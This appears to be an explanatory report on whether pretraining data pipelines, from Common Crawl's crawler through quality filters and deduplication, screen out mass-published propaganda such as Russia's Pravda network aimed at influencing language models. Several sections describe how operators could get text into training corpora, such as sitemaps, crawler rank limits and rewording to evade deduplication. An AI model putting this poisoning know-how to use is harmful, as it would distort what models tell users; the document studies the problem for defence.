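# Whether pretraining data filtering and deduplication screen out mass-published propaganda

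## Mass-published propaganda and the path from web page to training data

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a corpus of up to trillions of words, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Since 2023, a group of pro-Kremlin websites has published more than fifteen million articles, nearly all of them copies or machine translations. Some researchers believe the operators are writing more for the training process than for human readers. Developers clean web text before training and discard most of it, so a common reply to this worry is that bulk propaganda is the sort of text that cleaning removes. Whether that reply is right depends on how each cleaning step works and how much leftover text it takes to change a model.

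### How a web page becomes training text

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model works through a very large corpus and learns to predict each next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Baack (2024) explains in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that there is far too much of this text for people to write, label or review, so builders rely on automated selection. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by fine-tuning it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Text from the open web is used mainly in pretraining.

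Much pretraining data comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit founded in 2007 that gives away an archive of web pages in regular snapshots of roughly two billion pages each. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used some cleaned version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. These figures are dated, but the archive is still the raw material for open filtered corpora such as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3.

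Common Crawl is an unrepresentative sample of the web. Its crawler favours pages on domains that many other sites link to, and the collection leans heavily towards English. Its staff curate as little as they can, leaving in hate speech, for example, because some researchers want to study it. Keeping propaganda out is therefore left to whoever builds the training corpus. In 2024, Baack thought the popular cleaned versions of Common Crawl removed unwanted content poorly, because their filters were simple and mostly targeted pornography and leftover menu text. Cleaning has become more elaborate since.

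A page that ends up in a modern corpus has usually come through these steps:

1. The crawler finds the page, through links or through the site's own directory of its pages (a sitemap), and downloads its code.
2. Software extracts the main text, strips out menus and advertising, and identifies the language.
3. Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules, drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of odd symbols.
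4. A quality classifier, itself a small model, scores each page by its likeness to text that the builders chose as good. Low scorers go.
5. Duplicate removal finds identical and nearly identical documents by comparing their wording and discards the surplus.
6. The builders set the mixture. They decide how much text to take from the web and how much from encyclopedias, books or code, and they may show the model some documents more than once (upsampling).

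Dataset builders order these steps differently, and some also apply a blocklist of unwanted web addresses near the start. A page's inclusion probability, its chance of reaching the corpus, is the product of its chances of getting through each step. If the crawler captures half of a site's pages, the filters pass a tenth of those, and deduplication keeps a fifth of what remains, then one page in a hundred reaches the corpus (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01).

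Someone who publishes a message in bulk cares about the chance that at least one copy gets into the training data. If each of a hundred copies had a 1% chance of passing the crawler and the filters, independent of the others, at least one would pass about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real copies are not independent, because a classifier that rejects a text on one site will most likely reject it on every other site. Whether a page gets crawled depends more on chance, though, and a translation into another language goes through different filters.

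### The Pravda network

The main example of mass-published propaganda is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which is distinct from the newspapers named *Pravda*. VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure. Of these, 147 were portals for Russian and Ukrainian localities, the oldest dating from 2013. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared after the invasion of February 2022. The other five, active since June 2023, carried the "pravda" name and were aimed at Western countries.

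Software fills these sites by copying posts from Telegram channels and other social media accounts of Russian or pro-Russian figures, articles from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and notices from the websites of local institutions. None of the sites does any reporting. The software also machine-translates material for Western readers, sometimes with errors. One French page translated the surname of the minister Catherine Colonna as the French word for "column". VIGINUM counted 152,464 articles on the five Western sites in under three months of 2023. Those sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

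The network then spread far beyond Europe. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, traced that growth through 2024 and linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

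CheckFirst has since rebuilt its collection of the network's output from the sites' own archives. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that the collection held 15,046,455 articles on 28 October 2026, from 88 websites in 47 languages, going back to June 2023. The English-language hub accounts for 2.4 million, and the Spanish, French, German and US editions have between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. The network's output has levelled off, with 6.8 million articles published in 2025 (roughly 18,600 a day) and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026 (roughly 17,300 a day).

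The best-known older estimate of the network's size, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The US non-profit counted the articles that ten of the network's sites published over 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled the result up to 97 sites and a full year. It warned that the estimate was probably low, since the US edition, which was not in the sample, published more in 48 hours than all ten sampled sites together. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) then restated this projection as a count for 2024, and many others have repeated it as one. CheckFirst's totals leave only about three million articles for the period from June 2023 to the end of 2024. Based on CheckFirst's coverage, the figure is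 therefore too high for 2024 and was much too low as a forecast for 2025.

### Is the network aimed at AI models?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for deliberately placing text online so that large language models (LLMs) will take it in and reproduce its point of view. It believes that the Pravda network may exist for this purpose, though its case is circumstantial. The sites have no search function, their layout breaks, and scrolling sometimes fails. The audience is also small. The US edition drew 955 visits in December 2024, and the median Telegram channel attached to the network had eight subscribers. The Project argues that operators who wanted human readers would have built usable sites. It also points to the search optimisation that VIGINUM had found and to timing, since the network's "pravda" domains date from the months after ChatGPT came out.

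This is suggestive, but each observation has a more ordinary explanation. VIGINUM's inventory includes portals of similar design dating back to 2013, long before grooming chatbots was a plausible motive. The search optimisation can be explained as an attempt to rank in search engines. A cheap aggregator whose owner is paid by volume would also be likely to have a broken layout and no audience. The Project lists two other motives that could operate alongside grooming. One is to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources encounter the material, and the other is to make a claim seem truer by repeating it in several places. VIGINUM did not attribute any AI-related aim to the network in its 2024 report.

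There is better evidence of intent for other operators. According to NewsGuard, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, with plans for Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks meant to shape what people and chatbots understand about politics. This evidence shows that Russian influence operators think about AI models, but it doesn't establish what TigerWeb intended. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls it almost certain that the network aims to influence AI models, but that is an inference from the network's behaviour.

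The practice extends beyond Russia. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, reports on an Israel-funded outfit that publishes AI-written essays meant to be picked up by chatbots. Deduplication catches much less text when a model writes each piece afresh than when a script copies it. An operator who wanted to get propaganda into training data and understood the pipelines would therefore reword it. The Pravda network mostly does not reword its text, apart from translating it, so its operators either have a different aim or are pursuing this one badly.

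### Propaganda, falsehood, state media and spam

Much of the confusion about what filters should catch comes from conflating propaganda, falsehood, state media and spam. Propaganda is text published to advance a political cause. Falsehood depends on whether a claim is true. State media is defined by who owns or controls the publisher, and it includes editorially independent public broadcasters as well as mouthpieces. Spam is text produced in bulk and with little care. The Pravda network is propaganda and spam, it copies a good deal of state media, and some of what it copies is false. But the four labels don't all apply to everything it publishes. VIGINUM found that the network's older local portals were full of sports results and town festivals. Of 100 articles that the American Sunlight Project sampled from the US edition on 30 January 2025, 20 were about the previous day's air accident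 in Washington, which was real news.

Propaganda can be factually accurate. For example, an article might correctly report a Ukrainian retreat but omit Russia's losses in the advance. A fact-checker would find no errors in it, and if the prose is competent, a quality classifier would have no basis for scoring it lower. Such an article may well be more persuasive than a crude fabrication.

When the Pravda network copies an official statement from a Crimean government website, the original is a legitimate record that a historian might want a model to have read, but the fortieth copy on a Pravda subdomain is spam. Deduplication can remove the extra copies, but it normally keeps one, and the text is the same whether that copy comes from the government's site or a Pravda page. Screening out the network therefore does not necessarily screen out its message. NewsGuard makes the related point that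 blocking every Pravda domain would leave the original sources in place.

The usual cleaning tools screen text by style, repetition and web address. They don't check whether a claim is true or why somebody published it. Any success they have against propaganda is indirect, because propaganda is often also badly written, repetitive or hosted on disreputable sites.

### Excluded, diluted or without effect

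A model may show no trace of the network's articles because cleaning excluded them. The articles may also have entered the corpus but made up too small a share of all training tokens, or of the text on the relevant subject, to matter. Or the model may have trained on plenty of them without visibly changing, for example because it learned how pro-Kremlin sites write without learning to repeat their claims as fact. These cases look the same to an outside observer, but they don't offer the same protection. Exclusion lasts only as long as the filters keep working, and dilution is weakest on subjects that few other sources cover.

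DFRLab researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model would supply the rest. It completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word, so that text was evidently in the training data in some form. The model reproduced none of the tested articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concludes that being archived does not guarantee inclusion in the training data. That is true in general, but the test cannot show that these pages were excluded. Models memorise only a small part of what they train on, so the failure to recite the articles is equally consistent with their being excluded, being diluted by other data, or having no effect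 on the model.

Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations networks, is a clearer case of exclusion. On many of its sites, the article text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them, so it archives the pages without the article text. DFRLab could not run such a test on the Pravda network itself. About 40,000 of the network's English-language articles had reached Common Crawl by November 2025, but most of its output is newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023.

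### Why chatbot answers cannot settle the question

Asking a chatbot about one of the network's claims does not reliably show whether it learned the claim in training, because many chatbots search the web while they compose an answer. Such a chatbot can copy a claim from a Pravda page into its reply within seconds, with no training involved.

The most cited figure in this debate may reflect live search rather than pretraining. In early 2025 NewsGuard put 15 false claims from the Pravda network to ten leading chatbots and found that 33% of the 450 answers repeated them. One of those answers cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out, so the chatbot probably found it through live search.

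NewsGuard's article refers to chatbots' "retrieved data" in its opening sentence and later discusses saturating training data. Later accounts did not distinguish between the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* uses "training data" in its headline but quotes the sentence about retrieved data in the body. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network entered training data, and uses the audit of chatbot answers as support.

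Chatbots can also find such pages through search. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) contrasts grooming with the simpler possibility that a chatbot meets a data void, a topic that reputable sources barely cover, and cites whatever it finds there. Search and training can also expose a model to different publishers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, most of which went to open Russian state media and institutions. The study attributes the differences in exposure between languages mainly to retrieval, so its results are informative about search but provide very little evidence of what the models had already learned in training.

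Turning search off helps show what a model learned in training, but the evidence is still limited. An assistant may refuse to repeat a claim because of post-training, which can hide what the base model learned. If it does repeat the claim, it may not have learned it from the propaganda network. TASS or a Telegram channel may have published the same sentences first, or a newspaper may have quoted them to debunk them. Finding out what cleaning does to mass-published text requires examining the corpora and the steps that produce them.

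### The "screened out" argument

The American Sunlight Project holds that the larger a set of pro-Russian narratives is, the more likely a model is to integrate it. That would be a fair assumption if developers trained on everything they could download. The Project grants in a footnote that outsiders do not know whether dataset builders try to avoid duplicated text. This is still largely true for closed commercial models, but the builders of open corpora publish their methods, which typically include removing duplicates. If those methods work as intended, fifteen million copied articles could have little more effect on a model than the much smaller number of texts they copy.

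The sceptical case goes further than duplicates. It is a series of fallbacks, in which each premise deals with whatever has slipped past the one before, so a leak at one step does not sink it. The burden falls on the final premise, which has to cover everything that is left. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Crawlers rarely capture mass-published propaganda.
2. When they do capture it, it fails the quality filters.
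3. When it passes the filters, duplicate removal collapses the many copies into one or a few.
4. When copies remain even so, the weighting of sources, or sheer dilution among trillions of other tokens, makes them harmless.
5. Therefore mass-published propaganda does not appreciably change what a model absorbs in pretraining.

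## What the crawler captures

The sceptical argument assumes that crawlers rarely capture mass-published propaganda, and so far they have captured only a small share of the Pravda network's articles. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived perhaps 3% of the articles on the network's English-language site. The share is low because the crawler limits how many pages it takes from any site, whether or not anyone at Common Crawl recognises it as propaganda. But a site's limit depends on how well other sites link to it, and the limit for the Pravda network has probably risen.

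### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, works from a private database of web addresses. Sebastian Nagel, the organisation's crawl engineer, described the database in a reply to Thrush (2022) in the mailing list thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from the previous main crawl, from a small side crawl that runs just before each main one, and from sitemaps. An address is removed if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. Large sites have more pages than CCBot could ever fetch, so the database holds a limited number of addresses from each site, chosen partly at random.

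The ceiling depends on the site's rank by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain is to all other domains through links. In the standard definition, a domain's score is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A domain one link away adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no connecting path adds nothing. Suppose 88 sites all link to one another and no other site links to them. Each scores 87. If a hub that a million other domains link to then adds a link to one of the 88, that site gains about 500,000, because those million domains are now two links away. Links between sites in a propaganda network therefore raise their rank very little compared with a single link from a prominent site.

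Eight months later, in a reply to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, Nagel confirmed that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. According to its *About* page, Common Crawl still uses harmonic centrality to set crawling priorities, now alongside PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-linked sites.

Before each crawl, software draws up a list of pages to fetch. Each address's score starts from the page's link-based score, rises with each day since the last fetch and falls with each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page. Addresses that CCBot has never fetched get a larger bonus, while missing or unchanged pages get a penalty. The software skips addresses below a threshold and takes the rest in order from the highest score until the site reaches its limit. Limits apply to each host and to the whole domain, so subdomains share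 their parent domain's limit.

These rules make publishing in volume less effective. A site that goes from a thousand articles a day to ten thousand has ten times as many candidates for roughly the same number of places in the crawl. Its operators could register more domains, but each new one would start with few links and a low rank.

Site owners can also influence what the crawler captures. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers may or may not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but CCBot complies, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The file can also point to a sitemap, which CCBot uses to find pages without following links from elsewhere. This helps sites whose individual articles attract few links. However, a post in another mailing-list thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, explains that the crawler takes only a percentage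 of the links in sitemaps, and only for domains that count as important. Even small, cooperative sites get partial coverage. Suganthan Mohanadasan, who built a tool for checking coverage, reports in Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* that the July 2026 snapshot contained 42 of the 97 pages in the sitemap of Mohanadasan's own site.

As the Glassbridge case showed, CCBot doesn't run a page's scripts. Nagel told Shawn (2019), in *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*, that Common Crawl archives only the HTML, the code that the server sends first, without the accompanying JavaScript, images or style sheets. Mohanadasan confirms in a 2026 guide that CCBot still ignores scripts. A crawler that ran scripts as a browser does would capture text like Glassbridge's, so this unintended protection covers only corpora from Common Crawl and similarly simple crawlers.

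None of these rules depends on whether a page is true or why it was published. Common Crawl also encourages site owners to use them. Its *From SEO to AIO* (2025) urges businesses to get their content into AI training data, and its *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) presents a free guide to staying visible in the crawl. Propagandists can follow this advice as easily as businesses can.

### The Pravda network in the archive

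For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. The entire archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt file links to a sitemap of its articles, which makes the site easy to crawl. DFRLab thinks the rate of archiving rose because the domain had become more valuable to the crawler, which fits Nagel's account of limits that depend on rank. Common Crawl publishes its domain rankings, so this explanation would be easy to check, but DFRLab gives no rank for the site.

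The site grew much faster than the archived part of it. CheckFirst's collection held 2.4 million articles from the English-language hub in October 2026. If that hub has always supplied the same proportion of the network's output, it had published about 1.5 million articles by November 2025, and the 40,000 archived pages are a little under 3% of that. This estimate is rough because the count of archived pages may include repeats and pages that aren't articles. An independent audit has also counted far more "Pravda" pages than DFRLab did.

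A low capture rate also offers less protection when a story is published in many copies. If the network's software put one story into 20 language editions, each with an independent 3% chance of capture, Common Crawl would have a 46% chance of archiving at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). The real figure could be higher or lower, because DFRLab counted only English pages and editions on subdomains compete for the same crawl allowance. Even if Common Crawl misses every edition, it may already have the original from a Russian news agency.

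How many of the 40,000 pages a developer receives depends on which snapshots the developer uses. *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026) explains that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, so one snapshot contains only part of what the crawler has collected from a site. Old Pravda articles are pages of this kind, so a corpus built from a single snapshot would start with far fewer than 40,000 of them, while one that combined every snapshot could start with nearly all.

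### Official outlets

Selecting pages by links favours established state outlets over networks of obscure copy sites. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 domains that comply with Chinese information controls, including government websites and state media, and found content from 325. The exception was the Macao government's official site, according to an earlier abstract by Ahmed and Knockel (2024), *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*. The researchers were also concerned that a model learning Chinese from censored text misses whatever the censors removed.

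The count records only whether a domain is present, so a domain with one archived page counts as much as a domain with a million. CCBot samples widely and sets its limits by rank, so near-complete coverage of a list of prominent official sites is about what one would expect. The count does show that the crawl doesn't exclude state publishers. Later cleaning doesn't remove them all either, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb. A government with a well-linked broadcaster can already get its content into the archive, so it gains less from a copying network than the network's volume suggests.

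### What Llama could recite

DFRLab's completion tests went one step further, from the archive to a trained model. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 405B Base because few base models of that size are public. Their results cover several kinds of material:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word-for-word completion |
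| Reliable Russian News (RRN), a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No articles reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without the article text | No articles reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, plus some firms' contact details |
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 in November 2025 | No meaningful test possible, as most articles postdate the model's data |

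The Glassbridge results show that web design can affect what Common Crawl captures. DFRLab's spot checks found none of the script-loaded articles in the archive, but the same domains carried paid press releases as ordinary HTML, which Common Crawl could read. One came from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, and promoted a documentary about the Iraq War at the time of President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. Llama completed the release almost word for word and reliably gave the film's title, *The Legacy of War*. Llama did not necessarily learn the release from a Glassbridge site. DFRLab's illustration of it comes from PR Newswire, which distributes releases widely, so the training data could have included copies from many places.

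The RT and RRN capture counts measure different things, so the results don't show that a filter let one source through and stopped the other. RT's 17 captures are of a single article. Common Crawl publishes about one snapshot a month, so some snapshots must have held more than one copy. RRN's 10,000 captures cover a whole site, and many of its articles may have appeared only once or twice. A model is much more likely to recite a text that appears many times in its training data, so RRN may have been in the data even though the model didn't recite it. DFRLab doesn't report how many RRN articles it tried, which makes that failure even harder to interpret.

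The RT completion is stronger evidence because it shows that this text got through Meta's filtering and deduplication, whether from RT's own site or from a repost. But RT is a large broadcaster with many incoming links, so this result is weak evidence about whether text from a network of automatically filled copy sites would also get through.

### Would 40,000 pages skew a model's answers?

DFRLab writes that such a concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, a claim that goes well beyond these results. The audit measured how many pages were in the archive. It did not follow the Pravda pages through any developer's filters, and it had no model recent enough to show their effect.

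The Pravda pages are a negligible share of all text. The July 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. If all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one snapshot of that size, they would make up about one page in 53,500, and they are actually spread over many snapshots. DFRLab calls the number paltry beside the full archive and bases its argument on the pages' concentration in a few subjects. Concentration is the right thing to examine, but measuring it would require a count of everything else in the archive on the same subjects, which the audit doesn't have. DFRLab also treats all 40,000 pages as carrying Kremlin narratives, though the network copies plenty of ordinary news.

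DFRLab's best argument concerns the biological laboratories story, on which there was little reporting from outside Russia. A few thousand pages could make up much of the available text on a claim like that, but they would be a small share of the text on the war in Ukraine as a whole, which most of the world's newspapers have covered. DFRLab also expects a stronger effect in languages with less training data, which is plausible, but its figure covers only English. The audit supports the claim that these pages could skew answers on thinly covered subjects. No measurement supports its "almost certainly", and its failure to recover anything from RRN is a reason for caution. A first step toward testing the stronger claim would be to repeat the completion tests on a base model with a later cutoff.

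### Reliable publishers are leaving the crawl

Propaganda's share of the archive also depends on how much other publishers let crawlers collect, and many reliable publishers are closing their sites to AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, started with 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable and 710 it considers unreliable, and checked their robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one of these crawlers from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the unreliable ones.

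The gap is just as wide for Common Crawl, and it opened quickly. In September 2023, 4.8% of the reputable sites and 1.0% of the misinformation sites barred CCBot. By May 2025 the figures were 48.3% and 3.1%. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found the same pattern for OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. It was barred by 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones.

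Some servers refuse requests from particular crawlers even when their robots.txt files permit them. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Reputable and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot at nearly the same rate (24.8% and 25.6%), but reputable sites refused Anthropic-AI more often (18.0% and 10.2%). They did not run this test for CCBot. Their misinformation category also consists largely of English-language sites with poor factual records, which is not the same as state propaganda. The Pravda site's permissive setup fits the general pattern, but the study can't show how typical it is of propaganda networks.

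Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. This default could also shut out new propaganda domains, unless their operators change the setting. Large publishers tend to block crawlers on purpose. The BBC's main domain, for example, bars CCBot in its robots.txt file, and the July 2026 snapshot contains only three records from it.

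Publishers have also begun to demand that Common Crawl remove content it already holds. In late April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, asked Common Crawl to delete content at a publisher's request and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI (*News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). CNN, NBC and USA Today were among the 20 publishers opting out, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

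In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Its members include the Associated Press, the New York Times, Bloomberg and Fox (Search Engine Land, *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*). *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group told Common Crawl to stop collecting, keeping and sharing members' protected articles and to remove those already in its datasets. The group also questioned whether Common Crawl had been honouring earlier requests. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter but had previously denied misleading publishers, saying that removal was complex and still under way. Deletion is awkward because the archive's files are meant to stay unchanged once written. Common Crawl's public register of opt-outs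 already lists the BBC, the Guardian, Reuters and Le Monde, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites.

These withdrawals can raise propaganda's share even if propagandists do nothing more. Suppose an archive holds 100 pages on a subject, 98 from reliable outlets and two from a propaganda site. If half of the reliable pages disappear, the propaganda site's share rises from 2% to 3.9%. On a subject where the site already supplied most of the pages, its share would have less room to grow.

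Finished corpora show signs of such a shift. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025 and found that tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the total, while tokens from sites whose links are shared mainly by one side of US politics rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They do not claim that blocking caused either change, and a comparison of two years can't separate the effect of blocking from other changes in the web or the crawl. The second figure is also a poor proxy for propaganda because it evidently includes universities and research institutions. Word pairs typical of the left-leaning group include "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH".

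The loss is smaller for developers who have other sources. Corpora built from older snapshots still contain much of what publishers have since closed off, and some publishers have licensing deals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde let OpenAI's crawlers in while barring others. Developers who depend on new Common Crawl snapshots don't have that access. Common Crawl points to a 2025 conference paper that found almost no loss of general knowledge in models whose training data respected publishers' opt-outs. This result is reassuring for facts that thousands of open sites repeat, but much less so for recent, disputed events, where the missing newspapers may have done most of the original reporting.

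## What quality filters reward

A page in Common Crawl's archive still has to pass a developer's quality filters, which discard most web text. The filters probably remove the Pravda network's shortest pages, such as two-line reposts from Telegram. Longer articles are written well enough to pass the basic rules. Those in English may then go through a classifier that keeps text resembling a lesson or a helpful answer, and much ordinary news fails that test, regardless of who published it. A polished essay based on a false claim has a good chance of passing all of these filters.

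### How builders define quality

Builders of training corpora mostly judge the quality of text by how well models trained on it score on chosen tests. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained small models that differed only in their training text, and kept the filters that raised scores on eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and of school or college knowledge. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built the DCLM corpus in a similar way, with a fixed training recipe and 53 tests.

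The best mixture of pretraining data depends on the test used to choose it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) searched for the mixture of web pages that best prepared a model for each of two benchmarks. For MMLU, an exam in academic and professional subjects, the best mixture was heavy on science, history and health. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it leaned towards hobbies, fashion and tutorials. Adding slanted reports about the war in Ukraine to the corpus probably wouldn't change either score much, so a developer who relies on these scores is unlikely to notice them.

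### Fixed rules

The most widely used heuristic filters come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's model Gopher. *FLUX* (2026) still applies the same thresholds five years later. FineWeb uses the Gopher rules and adds some of its own:

| Feature | What a page needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Length | Between 50 and 100,000 words |
| Word length | An average of 3 to 10 characters |
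| Symbols | No more than one hash sign, and no more than one ellipsis, for every ten words |
| Layout | At most 90% of lines starting with a bullet point and at most 30% ending in an ellipsis |
| Letters | At least 80% of words alphabetic |
| Stop words | At least two very common words, such as "the" or "of" |
| Repeated phrases | The commonest two-word phrase takes up at most 20% of the characters, with lower limits for longer phrases |
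| Line endings (FineWeb) | More than 12% of lines end with punctuation |
| Repeated lines (FineWeb) | Less than 10% of characters are in duplicated lines |
| Short lines (FineWeb) | Less than 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters |

These rules remove a lot of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a set of rules modelled on an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, left 13% of the tokens. Some rules catch far more text than others. *AboutMe* (2024) tested the Gopher rules on a sample of web pages and found that the length and repetition rules caught the most, while the symbol rule affected only 0.135% of pages. FineWeb's three additions together removed about 22% of the tokens that reached them. Penedo and colleagues also tried an older rule that drops every line without closing punctuation. It raised scores more than any other single rule from the same set, but they left it out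 because it removed about 30% of all tokens.

The rules are meant to catch menus, keyword lists, error messages and gibberish. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb pipeline to other languages, explains that stop words don't indicate good writing, but that a page without them suggests either text that isn't natural language or a misidentified language. FineWeb2 therefore compiles a list of common words for each language and requires two of them on every page. Almost any newspaper article would pass, as would almost any competent translation of one. The repetition rules don't catch mass copying, because they count repeats within a single page, so finding copies of an article across sites is left to duplicate removal.

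### Classifiers and their good examples

The builders of a quality classifier choose its examples of good text, and that choice largely determines what it keeps. OpenAI set the pattern in 2020 with its filter for GPT-3, which learned to tell books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The filter gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1. OpenAI kept the page if a random number, drawn from a distribution that mostly gives small values, was greater than 1 − *s*, so the chance of keeping it was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. A page with a score of 1 was always kept, one with 0.5 was kept about 2.6% of the time, and one with 0 about once in 512. This randomness let in some pages unlike the examples. OpenAI's cleaning reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a cut of nearly 99%.

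Those examples favoured news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that the most common sources in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection included the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. Later builders shifted their model of good writing from news towards explanation.

For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a classifier with about 200,000 good examples. These came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and from highly rated posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. The classifier looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, and DCLM keeps the top 10% of the pages that reach it. Models trained on this selection averaged 41.0 on a core set of tests, compared with 37.5 for models trained on a selection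 based on examples like those used for GPT-3. After the fixed rules, duplicate removal and the classifier, the finished corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw pool of 240 trillion.

FineWeb-Edu filters FineWeb further to select educational text. Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school level so that it wouldn't favor technical papers. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This cut the dataset by 91%, from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

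NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC discards much less. In Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), *Nemotron-CC*, the builders argue that dropping 90% of the data leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. They scored pages with three classifiers, DCLM's and two educational ones of their own, and gave each page the highest of its three ranks. A page therefore needs to do well with only one of them. The result is a set of five quality levels:

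| Level | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| High | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 11.5% |
| Medium | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 20.4% |
| Low | 9.2% |

The full dataset includes all five levels, and a developer can decide how much of each to use. Su and colleagues also stopped applying the fixed rules to high-scoring pages, after finding that the rules removed 18% of the tokens that an educational classifier rated highly.

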